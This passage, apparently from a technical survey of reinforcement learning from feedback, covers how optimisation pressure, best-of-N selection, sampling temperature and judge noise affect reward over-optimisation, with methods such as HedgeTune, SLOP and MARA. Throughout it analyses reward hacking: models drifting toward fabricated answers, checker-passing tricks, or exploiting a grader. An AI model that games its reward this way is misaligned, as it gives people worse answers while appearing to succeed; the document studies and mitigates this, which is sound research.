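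The right increase may be smaller. To show that the bound is nearly attainable, Aouad and colleagues compare every pair among about √(2M) responses. This achieves a gain of the same form, with log(p√(2M)) in place of log(1 + 2pM). The new logarithm grows by 1.15 nats when the data grow tenfold, so the theory determines the right increase only to within a factor of two.

The formula also describes true reward levelling off rather than falling as the budget loosens. In the construction just described, each response's score is its expected true reward given the labels. The mean score then equals the mean true reward for any model trained on it, so a looser budget can't reduce the true reward. The decline that Gao and colleagues measured can occur only with a grader that lacks this property, such as one that overrates certain answers.

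Two of the theorem's assumptions limit how far it applies. It treats rewards as independent, so a label on one response gives no information about similar responses, and p has to represent all the generalising that a real reward model does. It also doesn't cover labels chosen with a grader's help, so sampling from the judge-optimised model might beat the bound.

### Testing the formula

Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from a 4-billion-parameter language model and formed 300 pairs per prompt. They trained reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. They then found the N at which best-of-N gave the highest average gold reward on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each.

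For the smallest reward model, trained on labels without noise, a straight line in √(log M) fitted this peak reward with an R² of 0.992. A line in log M fitted almost as well (0.990), while lines in √M (0.803) and M (0.571) fitted much worse. For the larger reward models, √(log M) gave R² values of 0.989 and 0.972, significantly better than log M. When noise changed about a third of the labels, log M fitted slightly better than √(log M) for the smallest model (0.954 against 0.951).

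The data can hardly distinguish the two leading formulas, because √(log M) is nearly a straight line in log M over this range. When the two curves are scaled to agree at both ends, they differ by at most about 4% of the total rise. The experiment also shows strongly diminishing returns, which is probably more useful to a developer planning a labelling budget.

It is weaker evidence for the rule about K, because the fits concern the height of the peak and not its location. Each increase in M also added new prompts, so the results don't separate the benefit of more comparisons from that of more varied ones. The gold standard was a model, and its preferences may be easier for another network to learn than people's. Aouad and colleagues selected among the base policy's responses with best-of-N, or reweighted them according to the tilt, rather than training a language model on the scores. The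 two methods gave similar results. They leave tests with human preferences and with training to future work.

### Converting between N, β and nats

To apply a KL budget to best-of-N, developers use the formula given earlier, log N − (N − 1)/N.

| N | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence (nats) | 0.64 | 1.84 | 3.17 | 4.55 | 5.91 |

These values are upper limits. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* proves that if no two outputs tie and no output has a base probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2N(N − 1)δ. For N = 64 and δ = 1 in 100,000, that is 0.08 nats. Long answers usually meet this condition, but short ones may not.

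With a pass/fail checker, most outputs tie, and the formula can greatly overestimate the divergence. If 20% of the base policy's outputs pass, best-of-64 almost always finds one that does. Its divergence is then close to that of the base policy filtered to passing outputs, which is −log 0.2, or 1.61 nats, about half the 3.17 in the table.

Pass/fail scores have an exact formula for the pressure. The tilt multiplies the odds of passing by exp(1/β), so

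1/β = logit(target pass rate) − logit(base pass rate), where logit(x) = log( x/(1 − x) )

Moving from 20% to 90% requires a pressure of log 9 + log 4, or 3.58, which is a β of 0.28. Dymetman also gives the cost in nats. With t for the target and b for the base pass rate, it is

KL = t · log(t/b) + (1 − t) · log( (1 − t)/(1 − b) )

For a target of 90%, the two formulas give:

| Base pass rate | Pressure 1/β | β | KL (nats) |
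|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.79 | 0.15 | 3.82 |
| 10% | 4.39 | 0.23 | 1.76 |
| 20% | 3.58 | 0.28 | 1.15 |
| 50% | 2.20 | 0.46 | 0.37 |

The same β therefore produces different pass rates for different base models, and Dymetman recommends specifying the target pass rate instead. The developer can estimate the base pass rate by running the checker on a batch of outputs and then calculate β.

The average pass rate is not enough to choose β when prompts differ in difficulty. Suppose the base policy passes 1% of the time on half the prompts and 39% on the other half, for an average of 20%. A pressure of 3.58 would raise the average to 90% if every prompt started at 20%, but here it raises the two pass rates to 27% and 96%, which average 61%. Reaching 90% overall takes a pressure of about 6.0, which the developer can find by applying the formula to each prompt and adjusting β until the average reaches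 90%.

The target also counts every answer the checker passes, whether or not it is correct. In the earlier example, where 20% of answers are right and 1% use a trick that always passes, a 90% pass rate would mean that 85.7% of all answers are right and 4.3% use the trick.

### Choosing the pressure with trusted labels

None of these conversions shows where the true reward peaks. Finding the peak takes held-out trusted labels.

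The developer can estimate the curve of true reward against pressure without any training. They label a sample of the base policy's outputs, weight each by exp(score/β), and take the weighted average of the labels for each prompt. They repeat this for several values of β, each of which gives one point on the curve. In the running example, 1,000 labels in the expected proportions would put the peak at about 9.

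The estimate becomes less reliable as pressure grows, because a few high-scoring outputs receive most of the weight. The effective sample size, (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights), is a common measure of this. In the example, 1,000 labels give an effective sample size of about 274 at a pressure of 9 and only 23 at a pressure of 20. A sample of 200 labels could easily contain no fabrication, and the estimated curve would then keep rising. The method therefore can't show that a high pressure is safe, though it can rule out one that is clearly too high.

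For best-of-N, *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) uses a similar calculation to get results for many values of N from one pool. It sorts a prompt's 256 outputs from lowest to highest score. If someone drew N of them without replacement, the output in position i would win with probability

C(i − 1, N − 1) / C(256, N)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Averaging the true rewards with these weights gives the expected result. With N = 16, the 32 highest-scoring outputs carry 89% of the weight, so experts could concentrate their labels there.

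Labelling the optimised model's outputs gives more dependable evidence. A developer can train once, save the model at intervals, and have experts rate a fresh sample from each saved version, drawn at the sampling temperature that users will get. Stopping at the best version is often as good as tuning the KL penalty coefficient β. Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward depended only on how far the model had moved, so a stronger KL penalty had the same effect as stopping earlier, though they warn that this may depend on other training settings. The training runs in *Rent-Seeking Language Models* used a β of only 0.005 and lasted 600 steps, and a gold reward model scored 10% of the training samples to monitor them.

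The choice need not be precise. In the running example, any pressure from 7 to 11 gives a mean true reward within 0.01 of the best. Even pressures of 5 and 9 are hard to tell apart, because their mean true rewards differ by only 0.045. With about 150 labels at each, that difference equals two standard errors. When the labels leave a range of pressures open, the lower end is safer, because too little pressure at worst leaves the true reward at the base policy's 0.518, while too much can reduce it almost to zero. For some kinds of error, even a strict KL limit gives no protection.

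The labels can also show whether a model is before or past the peak. For a given prompt, the rate at which mean true reward changes with pressure equals the covariance between score and true reward among the tilt's outputs at that pressure. More pressure therefore helps if higher-scoring outputs are still better on average. In the running example, the correlation between score and true reward is 0.72 at a pressure of 5, close to zero at 9, and −0.99 at 20. A developer could label several current outputs for each of many prompts and stop optimising once the average covariance within prompts is no longer clearly positive.

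Some training schemes increase the pressure without changing β. If a developer repeatedly trains to convergence and then makes the trained model the new reference for the KL penalty, each round adds another 1/β. With β = 0.2, four rounds bring the total pressure to 20. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared such resets with keeping the original reference and lowering β to β/i in round i, which has the same ideal optimum. Lowering β worked better than leaving it fixed, and resets worked best. The paper attributes this to resets keeping the model near the good outputs found in the previous round. A developer who uses resets still has to count the pressure accumulated over all rounds.

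### Tuning selection at inference

When the developer selects among outputs instead of training, changing the pressure is much cheaper. *HedgeTune*, a method that Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues introduce in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, uses a single set of outputs with both grader scores and true rewards. For best-of-N, it works as follows:

1. Replace each score with its rank u, from 0 to 1.
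2. For a candidate N, weight each output by N·u^(N−1), the density of the highest of N ranks.
3. Calculate the slope of the mean true reward as N changes, which is the weighted average of true reward × (1/N + log u).
4. Find the N at which the slope is zero, and round it to a whole number.

In the paper's worked example, the true reward is proportional to u¹²·(1 − u), scaled to a maximum of 1, so it rises with rank u and then drops sharply near the top. The mean true reward is 0.19 with one draw, 0.68 with 12 or 13 draws, and 0.27 with 100.

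HedgeTune can also tune soft best-of-N, the randomised version described earlier. The developer fixes N and adjusts how steeply the weights rise with the score. A third option, *Best-of-Poisson*, draws k + 1 outputs, where k is Poisson-distributed with mean μ, and keeps the highest-scoring one. Its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the lowest possible for the same average rank. A developer can therefore use it to preview the tilt on ranks at many levels of optimisation pressure without training a model for each.

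The method relies on a theorem that the mean true reward has at most one peak or trough as selection gets stronger. The paper states this for any bounded true reward, but it doesn't always hold. Suppose answers are good if they rank between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1%, and worthless otherwise. Best-of-3 then gives a good answer 61% of the time, best-of-30 only 7%, and best-of-1,000 63%, so the curve has both a peak and a trough. The search is safe if the true reward rises and then falls with rank, as it does in the running example. Otherwise the developer should plot the whole curve, which takes little extra work once the labels exist.

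One of the paper's experiments used 60,000 summaries of a single post, with the grader's ranking deliberately reversed at the top of the scale. Even when only the top 5% were in the wrong order, tuned soft best-of-N improved the expected true reward by about 10% over ordinary best-of-N once N reached about 50. In a more realistic experiment, small reward models were trained on a gold model's preferences, in some runs with 25% of the labels wrong. Tuning avoided the fall in gold reward in cases where it peaked and then declined. When a reward model's scores were inversely related to the gold reward throughout, the best setting was no selection.

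## Choosing the sampling temperature of the model and of the grader

A training run has two sampling temperatures. The model's temperature controls how varied its rollouts are, and the grader's temperature controls how much a language-model judge's ratings change when it rates the same output again. Both affect the scores that training uses, so a correction fitted at one temperature may be wrong at another. Some papers also call the KL coefficient β a temperature, because it divides the score in the tilt's exponent, but β is a separate setting that controls how hard training optimises.

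### What token temperature does

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. The network computes a number called a logit for every possible next token and converts the logits into probabilities. *Token temperature*, T, enters this conversion, in a standard formula that *SCOPE-RL* (2025) gives for reinforcement learning:

P(token) = exp( logit/T ) / Σ exp( logit/T ), summed over all tokens

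A T of 1 leaves the model's own probabilities unchanged. Any other value raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results, so a T below 1 favours the most likely tokens and a T above 1 evens out the probabilities. As T approaches zero, the model always picks the most likely token, which is called *greedy* decoding. If each answer in the running example were a single token, the base policy would change with T as follows.

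| T | Plain | Thorough | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 80.7% | 19.3% | 0.009% |
| 1.0 | 70.0% | 29.7% | 0.3% |
| 1.2 | 66.7% | 32.6% | 0.7% |
| 1.5 | 62.9% | 35.5% | 1.7% |

A developer who collected labels at a temperature of 0.6 would almost never see the fabrication, but it would then appear about 78 times as often during training at 1.2.

Real answers have many tokens, so applying a temperature to each token is not the same as raising the probabilities of whole answers to a power. Suppose a model begins a solution with A 60% of the time and then has ten equally likely ways to finish, so each complete A solution has a probability of 6%. It begins with B the other 40% of the time and always finishes the same way. Sampling each token at T = 0.5 squares the first-token probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1, which gives A a share of 69%. Squaring and rescaling the probabilities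 of complete solutions gives A a share of only 18%, because the one B solution is much more likely than any single A solution.

Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, derive the size of this difference. For a power α and a token temperature of 1/α,

(odds of A against B with whole-output powers) / (odds with token temperature) = exp( (1 − α) · (H(A) − H(B)) )

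H is the Rényi entropy of order α, which measures how varied the possible continuations are. It equals log k when there are k equally likely continuations. In the example, α is 2, H(A) is log 10 and H(B) is zero, so the odds differ by a factor of ten. Computing H exactly would require the probabilities of all possible continuations, so no token-by-token rule that takes little compute can reproduce the effect of raising the probabilities of whole outputs to a power.

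Tomihari and Sato also show that the whole-output version is a tilt in which the score is the base policy's log-probability and α = 1 + 1/β. Lowering the token temperature only roughly approximates that tilt, and it doesn't use the grader.

### Rollout temperature

With a pass/fail checker, GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every rollout gets the same verdict. If a prompt has a pass rate of p and the group has G independent rollouts, the probability of this is

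P(no signal) = p^G + (1 − p)^G

| Pass rate | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | 0.003% | under 0.001% |
| 80% or 20% | 16.8% | 2.8% | 0.1% |
| 90% or 10% | 43.0% | 18.5% | 3.4% |
| 99% or 1% | 92.3% | 85.1% | 72.5% |

A low temperature tends to push pass rates towards these extremes. Suppose a prompt has one right and one wrong single-token answer, and the model is right 70% of the time at T = 1. Groups of eight samples give no signal 5.8% of the time. Lowering T to 0.6 raises the pass rate to 80% and the chance of no signal to 17.5%, while raising T to 1.2 reduces that chance to 4.1%.

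Developers often drop groups whose rollouts all get the same reward, because they provide no signal. At a pass rate of 90%, developers must then generate about 14 rollouts for each useful group of eight. Keeping the uniform groups also has a drawback, according to *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), because any KL penalty still acts on them and gains weight relative to the reward. With a reward model, nearly identical rollouts rarely get exactly the same score, but GRPO's standardisation magnifies the small differences between their scores.

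High sampling temperatures produce unusual text. In *Before and After Temperature* (2026), a study of creative writing, a temperature of 1.5 moved about 13 percentage points of probability from tokens that were plausible under the model to tokens that were not. If this happened independently at every step, 94% of 20-token passages would contain at least one implausible token because of the shift. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reports that a base model's performance dropped above a temperature of 1 as its text became less coherent, whereas a model already trained with reinforcement learning stayed fairly stable. Too much randomness can also make every rollout in a group wrong, which again leaves no signal. If developers checked the grader only on ordinary outputs, they have no evidence about how it scores garbled ones.

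### Experiments with rollout temperature

In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) compared temperatures of 0.6 and 1.2 on a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. At 0.6, both the average reward and accuracy on AIME 2024 fell substantially early in training. At 1.2, the reward started lower but rose steadily and ended up higher than at 0.6. The higher temperature also did better when they repeated the comparison late in training, even though a strong model might seem to need less variety. It delayed *entropy collapse*, in which a model's outputs lose nearly all their variety, but did not prevent it. They warn that the best temperature may depend on the model.

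The Skywork team trained an early version of a 32-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with rollout temperatures of 0.6 and 1.0, using groups of 16, and tested both models at 0.6. At a rollout temperature of 0.6, output variety either started very low or collapsed within about 100 steps, and learning was slower and eventually stalled. At 1.0, accuracy was lower at first but improved more in the end. The team suspects that when rollouts are very similar, the update concentrates on the few tokens they share, even if the group contains both right and wrong answers. If so, the no-signal formula underestimates the harm of a low temperature.

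For programming, *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) tested temperatures of 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 on an 8-billion-parameter model. Lower temperatures made training steadier but the results worse, while high ones risked an "entropy explosion", the opposite of entropy collapse. *Technical Report* (2025), on models for the Q programming language, found signs of better early exploration at temperatures up to 0.8 and instability at much higher ones.

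These results favour a temperature near 1, or somewhat above it for a model that already reasons well. But all four studies used tasks whose answers a program can check, where strange text rarely passes by accident. Varied outputs have many more ways to score too highly under a reward model, and none of the studies measured that risk. Before training on a reward model, a developer could sample a batch at each candidate temperature, look at how much the outputs in a group differ, and have experts label some of the highest-scoring ones.

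Other researchers adjust the temperature during training. *Temperature as a Meta-Policy* (2026) ran GRPO at 0.9, 1.2 and 1.5 and calculated the temperature at which each rollout would have been most likely. The fixed settings generally did not match these temperatures, so the method adapts the temperature as training proceeds. *Look Inward to Explore Outward* (2026) trains a second policy that sets the temperature for every token. Changing the temperature also changes the mix of outputs the grader scores, so a developer using such a method would have to check the grader more than once.

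### One rating, several ratings or a distribution

A language-model judge's ratings are also sampled, and they can vary a lot for the same response. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 judges rate the responses to 5,000 prompts, drawing ten ratings per response at a temperature of 0.7. The share of ratings that matched the response's most frequent rating was 70% to 80% for the steadiest judges and 40% to 50% for the least steady.

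The effect of rating noise on training depends on the method. If the grader draws a fresh rating for every rollout, the noise makes updates less precise but averages out, because the tilt toward higher-rated answers depends on the mean rating. Best-of-N is affected more because it may pick an answer whose rating was high by chance. With eight equally good answers and rating noise with a standard deviation of one point, the winner's rating would be about 1.4 points too high on average.

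Greedy decoding removes most of the noise but can hide differences between answers. Suppose a judge gives answer A a 7 with probability 0.55 and an 8 otherwise, and gives answer B a 7 with probability 0.55 and a 4 otherwise. Greedy decoding rates both answers 7, although their mean ratings are 7.45 and 5.65. Greedy decoding also doesn't make the judge consistent in other ways. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measured two kinds of inconsistency in two Qwen3 judges and found almost no change between temperatures of 0.1 and 0.9.

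The simplest way to recover the mean is to draw several ratings and average them. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) uses eight, which divides the standard deviation of the noise by √8, or about 2.8. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), the standard deviation of a judge's scores for the same response rose from 0.07 at a temperature of 0 to 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1.0, but the rank correlation between the average of five scores and the intended level of sycophancy stayed at about 0.88. This test was easy because the 30 responses came from three widely separated levels.

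A developer with access to the judge's token probabilities can calculate the mean in a single pass:

score-token mean = Σ i · P(rating i), with the probabilities of the allowed ratings rescaled to add up to one

This value is the same every time and rarely produces ties, which are common with written ratings. Girrbach and colleagues had 12 judges rate pairs of responses on a 10-point scale. The judges gave both responses the same rating in 23% to 48% of pairs, even though the responses differed in quality according to GPT-4. The table compares written ratings with score-token means for four judges. The first two result columns give average accuracy on ten sets of pairs, with ties broken at random. The last two give the rank correlation with GPT-5-mini's ordering of answers from 22 models to the same prompt.

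| Judge | Pairs, written | Pairs, token mean | Ranking, written | Ranking, token mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 74% | 80% | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76% | 80% | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Selene-1 70B | 78% | 82% | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3 14B | 74% | 64% | 0.40 | −0.15 |

The method improved three judges but made the fourth, Qwen3, much worse. Training on Qwen3's token means could push a model towards worse answers, even though Qwen3's written ratings were about as good as Phi-4's. Another judge, Prometheus, did not follow the prompt, so its token means were useless. For Qwen3, a small classifier trained on the judge's internal activations reached 78% and 0.46, but training it requires preference data. A few hundred trusted labels are enough to detect a failure as large as Qwen3's before training starts.

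The token mean also helps less when the judge writes out its reasoning first. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports that the reasoning often concentrates the probability on one rating, so the mean is close to the most likely rating. Another sample of reasoning might lead to a different rating, and only repeated sampling would reveal this.

### Fitting the correction at the training settings

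A correction depends on how noisy the scores are. Suppose the judge's long-run mean ratings vary between outputs with a standard deviation of one point, and a single rating adds independent noise with the same standard deviation. Half the variance in single ratings is then noise, so a straight line that predicts true reward from a single rating is half as steep as one that predicts it from the long-run mean. With averages of eight ratings, the line is 8/9 as steep. A developer who fitted the correction to averages of eight but trained on single ratings would make the gaps between corrected scores about 1.8 times too wide, which is equivalent to multiplying the optimisation pressure on the noisy scores by the same factor.

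The developer should fix the judge's prompt, temperature and number of ratings before fitting the calibration, and keep them unchanged for the whole run. The developer should also sample the outputs for labelling at the rollout temperature that training will use, or reweight them to match it.

### Tempering the base policy along with the reward

The base policy's own probabilities contain information that a faulty grader lacks. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, use it by adding a power α to the tilt:

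target(y) = base(y)^α · exp( score(y)/β ) / Z

An α above 1 penalises outputs that are unlikely under the base policy. In the running example, the fabrication is 99 times less likely than the thorough answer, and α = 2 squares this ratio to 9,801. At a pressure of 20, this reduces the share of fabrications from 35.5% to 0.6% and raises the mean true reward from 0.516 to 0.795. With α = 1, the mean true reward cannot exceed about 0.734 at any pressure. The improvement occurs because the bad answer is rarer than the good one. The same setting would suppress an excellent answer if that were the rare one, so α has to be set using trusted labels.

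The method works by selecting among finished outputs:

1. For each calibration prompt, draw several candidates from the base policy and record each one's log-probability, score and true reward.
2. Weight each candidate by exp( (α − 1) · log base(y) + score(y)/β ). The exponent has α − 1 because the candidates already come from the base policy.
3. Adjust α and 1/β by gradient ascent to raise the weighted average of the true rewards, with an optional penalty on large values.
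4. Fix both settings. For each new prompt, draw fresh candidates and pick one at random using the weights, or take the one with the highest weight.

The penalty keeps the settings finite. In the running example, as α increases from 2 and the pressure increases with it from 20, the mean true reward approaches 0.8 without reaching it.

Wang and colleagues first tested this on ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, with the image-reading model LLaVA-1.5-7B and an artificial grader whose accuracy they controlled. They calibrated on 200 questions and tested on 4,041. Without the grader, the model was right 63.4% of the time when sampled and 66.1% with greedy decoding. As the grader got worse, calibration shifted weight from the grader to the model, and accuracy declined gradually towards these baselines instead of falling as far as the grader's. When the grader was right less than 40%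 of the time, roughly the rate for random guessing, calibration gave its score a negative weight and so treated its choices as evidence against an answer. HedgeTune, which Wang and colleagues describe as essentially the case with α fixed at 1 and no negative weights, would give such a grader no weight.

The same formula can combine several models, with a separate weight for each one's log-probability or score. This general version is called SLOP, for *sharpened logarithmic opinion pool*. On GSM8K, one small language model wrote up to 200 candidate solutions, and four models, including the one that wrote them, scored them by average log-probability per token. Averaging per token avoids a bias against long answers. Calibration again used 200 questions. The table shows accuracy averaged over different numbers of candidates.

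| Model writing the candidates | One sample | SLOP, random pick | SLOP, highest weight | Best of the best-of-N baselines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7% | 60.1% | 62.8% | 59.4% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1% | 64.2% | 66.0% | 63.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6% | 76.1% | 76.9% | 75.5% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5% | 83.9% | 84.3% | 84.5% |

Most of the gain over a single sample comes from choosing among several samples by any method, since the best version of best-of-N is within 3.4 points of SLOP in every row. For the two weakest writers, calibration put most of the weight on Phi-3.5-mini, the strongest of the four models. A single sample from Phi-3.5-mini was right more often than SLOP with any of the other three as the writer, so a developer with access to all four would do better to start with Phi-3.5-mini.

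The calibration takes little work when a program can compare each candidate with a known answer. If experts had to judge the candidates instead, 200 prompts with 20 candidates each would require 4,000 judgements. Wang and colleagues call their experiments a proof of concept, and they applied the method only at inference. In principle, a developer could train towards the same target by adding β(α − 1) · log base(y) to every score, but the experiments do not show how a model would respond to that reward over a long run.

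## What a model of limited capacity learns from the target

The tilt is the best possible distribution in theory, but a network can learn only distributions it can represent. A model is *misspecified* when no setting of its parameters reproduces the target. What the model learns then depends on how training measures the distance to the target, and an error in the scores can have much more or much less influence than it would under the tilt.

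### Why a network may miss the target

A language model has to choose each token before it has written the rest. Suppose the target is the filtered model, which is the base policy restricted to outputs that pass a checker. To match it, the network has to choose tokens with probability

filtered(token | text so far) = base(token | text so far) × P(pass | text so far + token) / P(pass | text so far)

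Here P(pass | …) is the probability that the base policy, continuing from that text, would produce a passing output. The network therefore has to compute, at every token, how all the possible continuations would turn out. A program can quickly check a finished Sudoku grid, but computing how often each first digit leads to a valid grid may require solving the puzzle. For scores in general, the same formula holds with the probability of passing replaced by the average of exp(score/β) over the continuations.

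In principle, any distribution over texts can be written token by token, but each token may take too much computation. Dymetman cites *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*, by Lin and colleagues, for the result that when some ordinary language models are filtered by simple checkers, no token-by-token network can match the filtered model. He adds that researchers suspect the same is true of checkers that only look for a particular word.

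### Missing good outputs or leaking onto bad ones

A small example shows what a limited model does instead. Suppose an answer has two words, each A or B, and the checker passes AA and BB. The base policy gives each of the four combinations a probability of 25%. The model in training has to choose each word without seeing the other, so it cannot learn to make them match. The table shows the tilt at a pressure of 5 and the limited model closest to it under each order of the KL divergence.

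| Distribution | AA | BB | AB or BA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Tilt | 49.7% | 49.7% | 0.7% |
| Limited model with the lowest KL(model ‖ tilt) | 98.6% | 0.005% | 1.4% |
| Limited model with the lowest KL(tilt ‖ model) | 25% | 25% | 50% |

KL(model ‖ tilt), the reverse KL, is an average over the model's outputs. It becomes large when the model produces outputs that are very unlikely under the tilt, but dropping BB altogether raises it only a little. The limited model therefore ends up producing just one right answer, either AA or BB. KL(tilt ‖ model), the forward KL, is an average over the tilt's outputs, so it becomes large when the model gives any of them too little probability. Minimizing it here keeps both right answers, but half of the model's outputs are wrong, which is no better than the base policy.

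Training with the usual KL penalty minimises the reverse KL, as the identity for J showed. Fine-tuning on outputs weighted by exp(score/β) minimises the forward KL. People often call the first "mode-seeking" and the second "mass-covering". *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) points out that these descriptions fit only models that can't reach the target. A flexible enough model trained to the optimum reaches the target with either method.

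### How a lower β narrows a limited model

With a pass/fail checker, the tilt approaches the filtered model as β falls. Dymetman argues that a limited model tends instead to collapse onto a few passing outputs. J is the pass rate minus β times the divergence from the base policy, so when β is small, a slightly higher pass rate outweighs a much larger divergence. The easiest way for a network to reach a very high pass rate is to memorise passing outputs. To repeat one fixed text, it only has to learn the next token at each point, whereas spreading its probability correctly over all passing outputs requires the look-ahead described above.

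His first example has five possible outputs. The base policy assigns probabilities of 10%, 22% and 18% to the three passing outputs and 25% to each of the two failing ones. The table compares four candidate models, with J worked out from his figures.

| Candidate | Passing outputs | Pass rate | KL from base (nats) | J at β = 0.1 | J at β = 0.05 | J at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered model | 20%, 44%, 36% | 100% | 0.69 | 0.931 | 0.965 | 0.993 |
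| Diverse | 18.6%, 40.9%, 33.5% | 93% | 0.44 | 0.886 | 0.908 | 0.926 |
| Concentrated | 5%, 5%, 88% | 98% | 1.22 | 0.858 | 0.919 | 0.968 |
| Single output | 100%, 0%, 0% | 100% | 2.30 | 0.770 | 0.885 | 0.977 |

The filtered model has the highest J in all three columns. If the network can't represent it, the best of the remaining three is the diverse candidate when β is above about 0.064, the concentrated candidate when β is between about 0.019 and 0.064, and the single output when β is lower. Yet matching the filtered model would require moving only 7% of the diverse candidate's probability, compared with 54% of the concentrated candidate's.

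Dymetman then trained a tiny model and calculated every quantity exactly. Its outputs are three tokens long, each token is 0, 1 or 2, and the checker passes an output if the first and last tokens match. The base policy passes about 35% of the time. The model in training chooses its last token based only on the middle one, so it has no access to the first token, which it needs to copy. Entropy, which measures the variety of the outputs, is about 3.1 nats for the base policy and 2.0 for the filtered model.

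| Pressure 1/β | Entropy (nats) | Most common outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.52 | 000 (37%) |
| 5 | 1.10 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 10 | 0.22 | 000 (97%) |
| 20 | 0.06 | 000 (99.3%) |

The model learned to repeat one token three times, which makes the first and last tokens match without the model having to compare them. The six other passing outputs make up about 49% of the filtered model's outputs, but they had nearly vanished from the trained model's by a pressure of 5. Results were similar with other randomly chosen base policies.

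The same limited model could have come much closer to the filtered model. The version with the lowest forward KL from the filtered model keeps far more variety than the collapsed model, but it passes only 39% of the time, barely more often than the base policy. The collapsed model would be better for a user who needs one passing answer, but not for a user who needs many different ones or suspects that the checker is wrong about 000.

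Training can also collapse when the model has enough capacity to match the target. Dymetman let the last token depend on both earlier ones, so the model could represent the filtered model exactly, but training from the base policy still collapsed at high pressure. Early in training, the reward for a higher pass rate was so strong that the model settled on a few outputs before it got near the target. Starting from a model already trained at moderate pressure reduced the collapse substantially. This is some reason to raise the pressure in stages, although the evidence comes from a model with 27 possible outputs.

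Liu, Wei and Zimmert (2026) prove in *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* that training can also fail to find the best model within a limited class. They study a student model that learns from a teacher; here, the teacher would be the tilt. Common methods evaluate each candidate student on text that its earlier versions wrote. A good candidate can then look bad because of mistakes in situations it would rarely reach on its own, and in their example training may keep a much worse one. Their solution is to give less weight to passages the candidate would seldom write.

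### Targets that are narrow to begin with

Even a network that matches the tilt perfectly can lose variety, as GX-Chen and colleagues show. The tilt doesn't change the odds between answers with equal scores, so a right answer that is 100 times as common as another stays 100 times as common at any β. For the two to become equally likely, the rarer one needs a higher score, by

β × log 100 = 4.6β

At β = 0.001, reportedly a common value, a score difference of only 0.0046 multiplies the odds of one answer over another by about 100. A difference of 0.1 multiplies them by e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³. Tiny score differences therefore determine which right answer the model keeps, and many graders are not accurate enough for those differences to be meaningful.

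With a KL penalty, the optimum gives every output a probability above zero, but that probability can be negligible. In the running example, the tilt at a pressure of 40 gives the plain answer less than once in 100 million times. The proof in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) therefore does not rule out this kind of collapse, although the paper concludes from the nonzero probabilities that the model cannot collapse.

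Reversing the penalty to KL(base ‖ model), which GRPO's penalty in effect does, is no remedy either. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the optimum then has a different form:

model(y) = β · base(y) / ( Λ − score(y) )

Λ is a constant slightly above the highest score, chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. In the running example with β = 0.05, this optimum fabricates 87% of the time, compared with 35.5% for the tilt. The reversed penalty discourages a model from dropping outputs that were common in the base policy, but it does little to stop the model from overproducing a rare one. (GRPO also rescales the scores, so its own optimum would be different again.)

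Their remedy, *Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation* (MARA), changes the scores so that all good answers become equally likely under the tilt. The developer sets a threshold for a good score. In each batch, the method finds the good output z that is most likely under the base policy, and gives every good output y a new score:

new score(y) = score(z) + β · ( log base(z) − log base(y) )

Scores below the threshold don't change.

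GX-Chen and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-3B to pick 1 or 2 at random and rewarded either number equally. Under ordinary training with a range of values for β, all but one run ended up giving only one number. Most settled on 1, which the base policy already favoured. The equal-score argument can't explain any runs that settled on 2, and even those that settled on 1 lost more variety than the tilt alone would cause, so the training process must have contributed. With MARA, many runs gave both numbers about equally often and still followed the required format.

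A second test gave creative requests to a 1.7-billion-parameter chat model. RLOO is a simpler relative of GRPO. Training did not use the second reward model. The last column shows the number of meaningfully different answers to the same request.

| Training | Score from the training reward model | Score from a second reward model | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.94 | 1.17 | 4.01 |
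| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 3.88 |
| MARA, usual penalty | 15.42 | 1.45 | 4.14 |
| MARA, reversed penalty | 15.33 | 1.60 | 4.62 |

RLOO reached the highest score on the reward model it trained on, but both versions of MARA scored higher than RLOO on the second reward model. Some of RLOO's gain may therefore have come from exploiting its grader. However, the standard errors on the second model's scores are about 0.1, so only the reversed-penalty version of MARA is clearly ahead of RLOO. No people rated the answers, and all four trained models scored below the untrained model on a measure of variety in meaning. In two drug-design tasks, MARA found on average 4% to 12% more unique high-scoring molecules than the method it modified, though the results varied a lot between runs.

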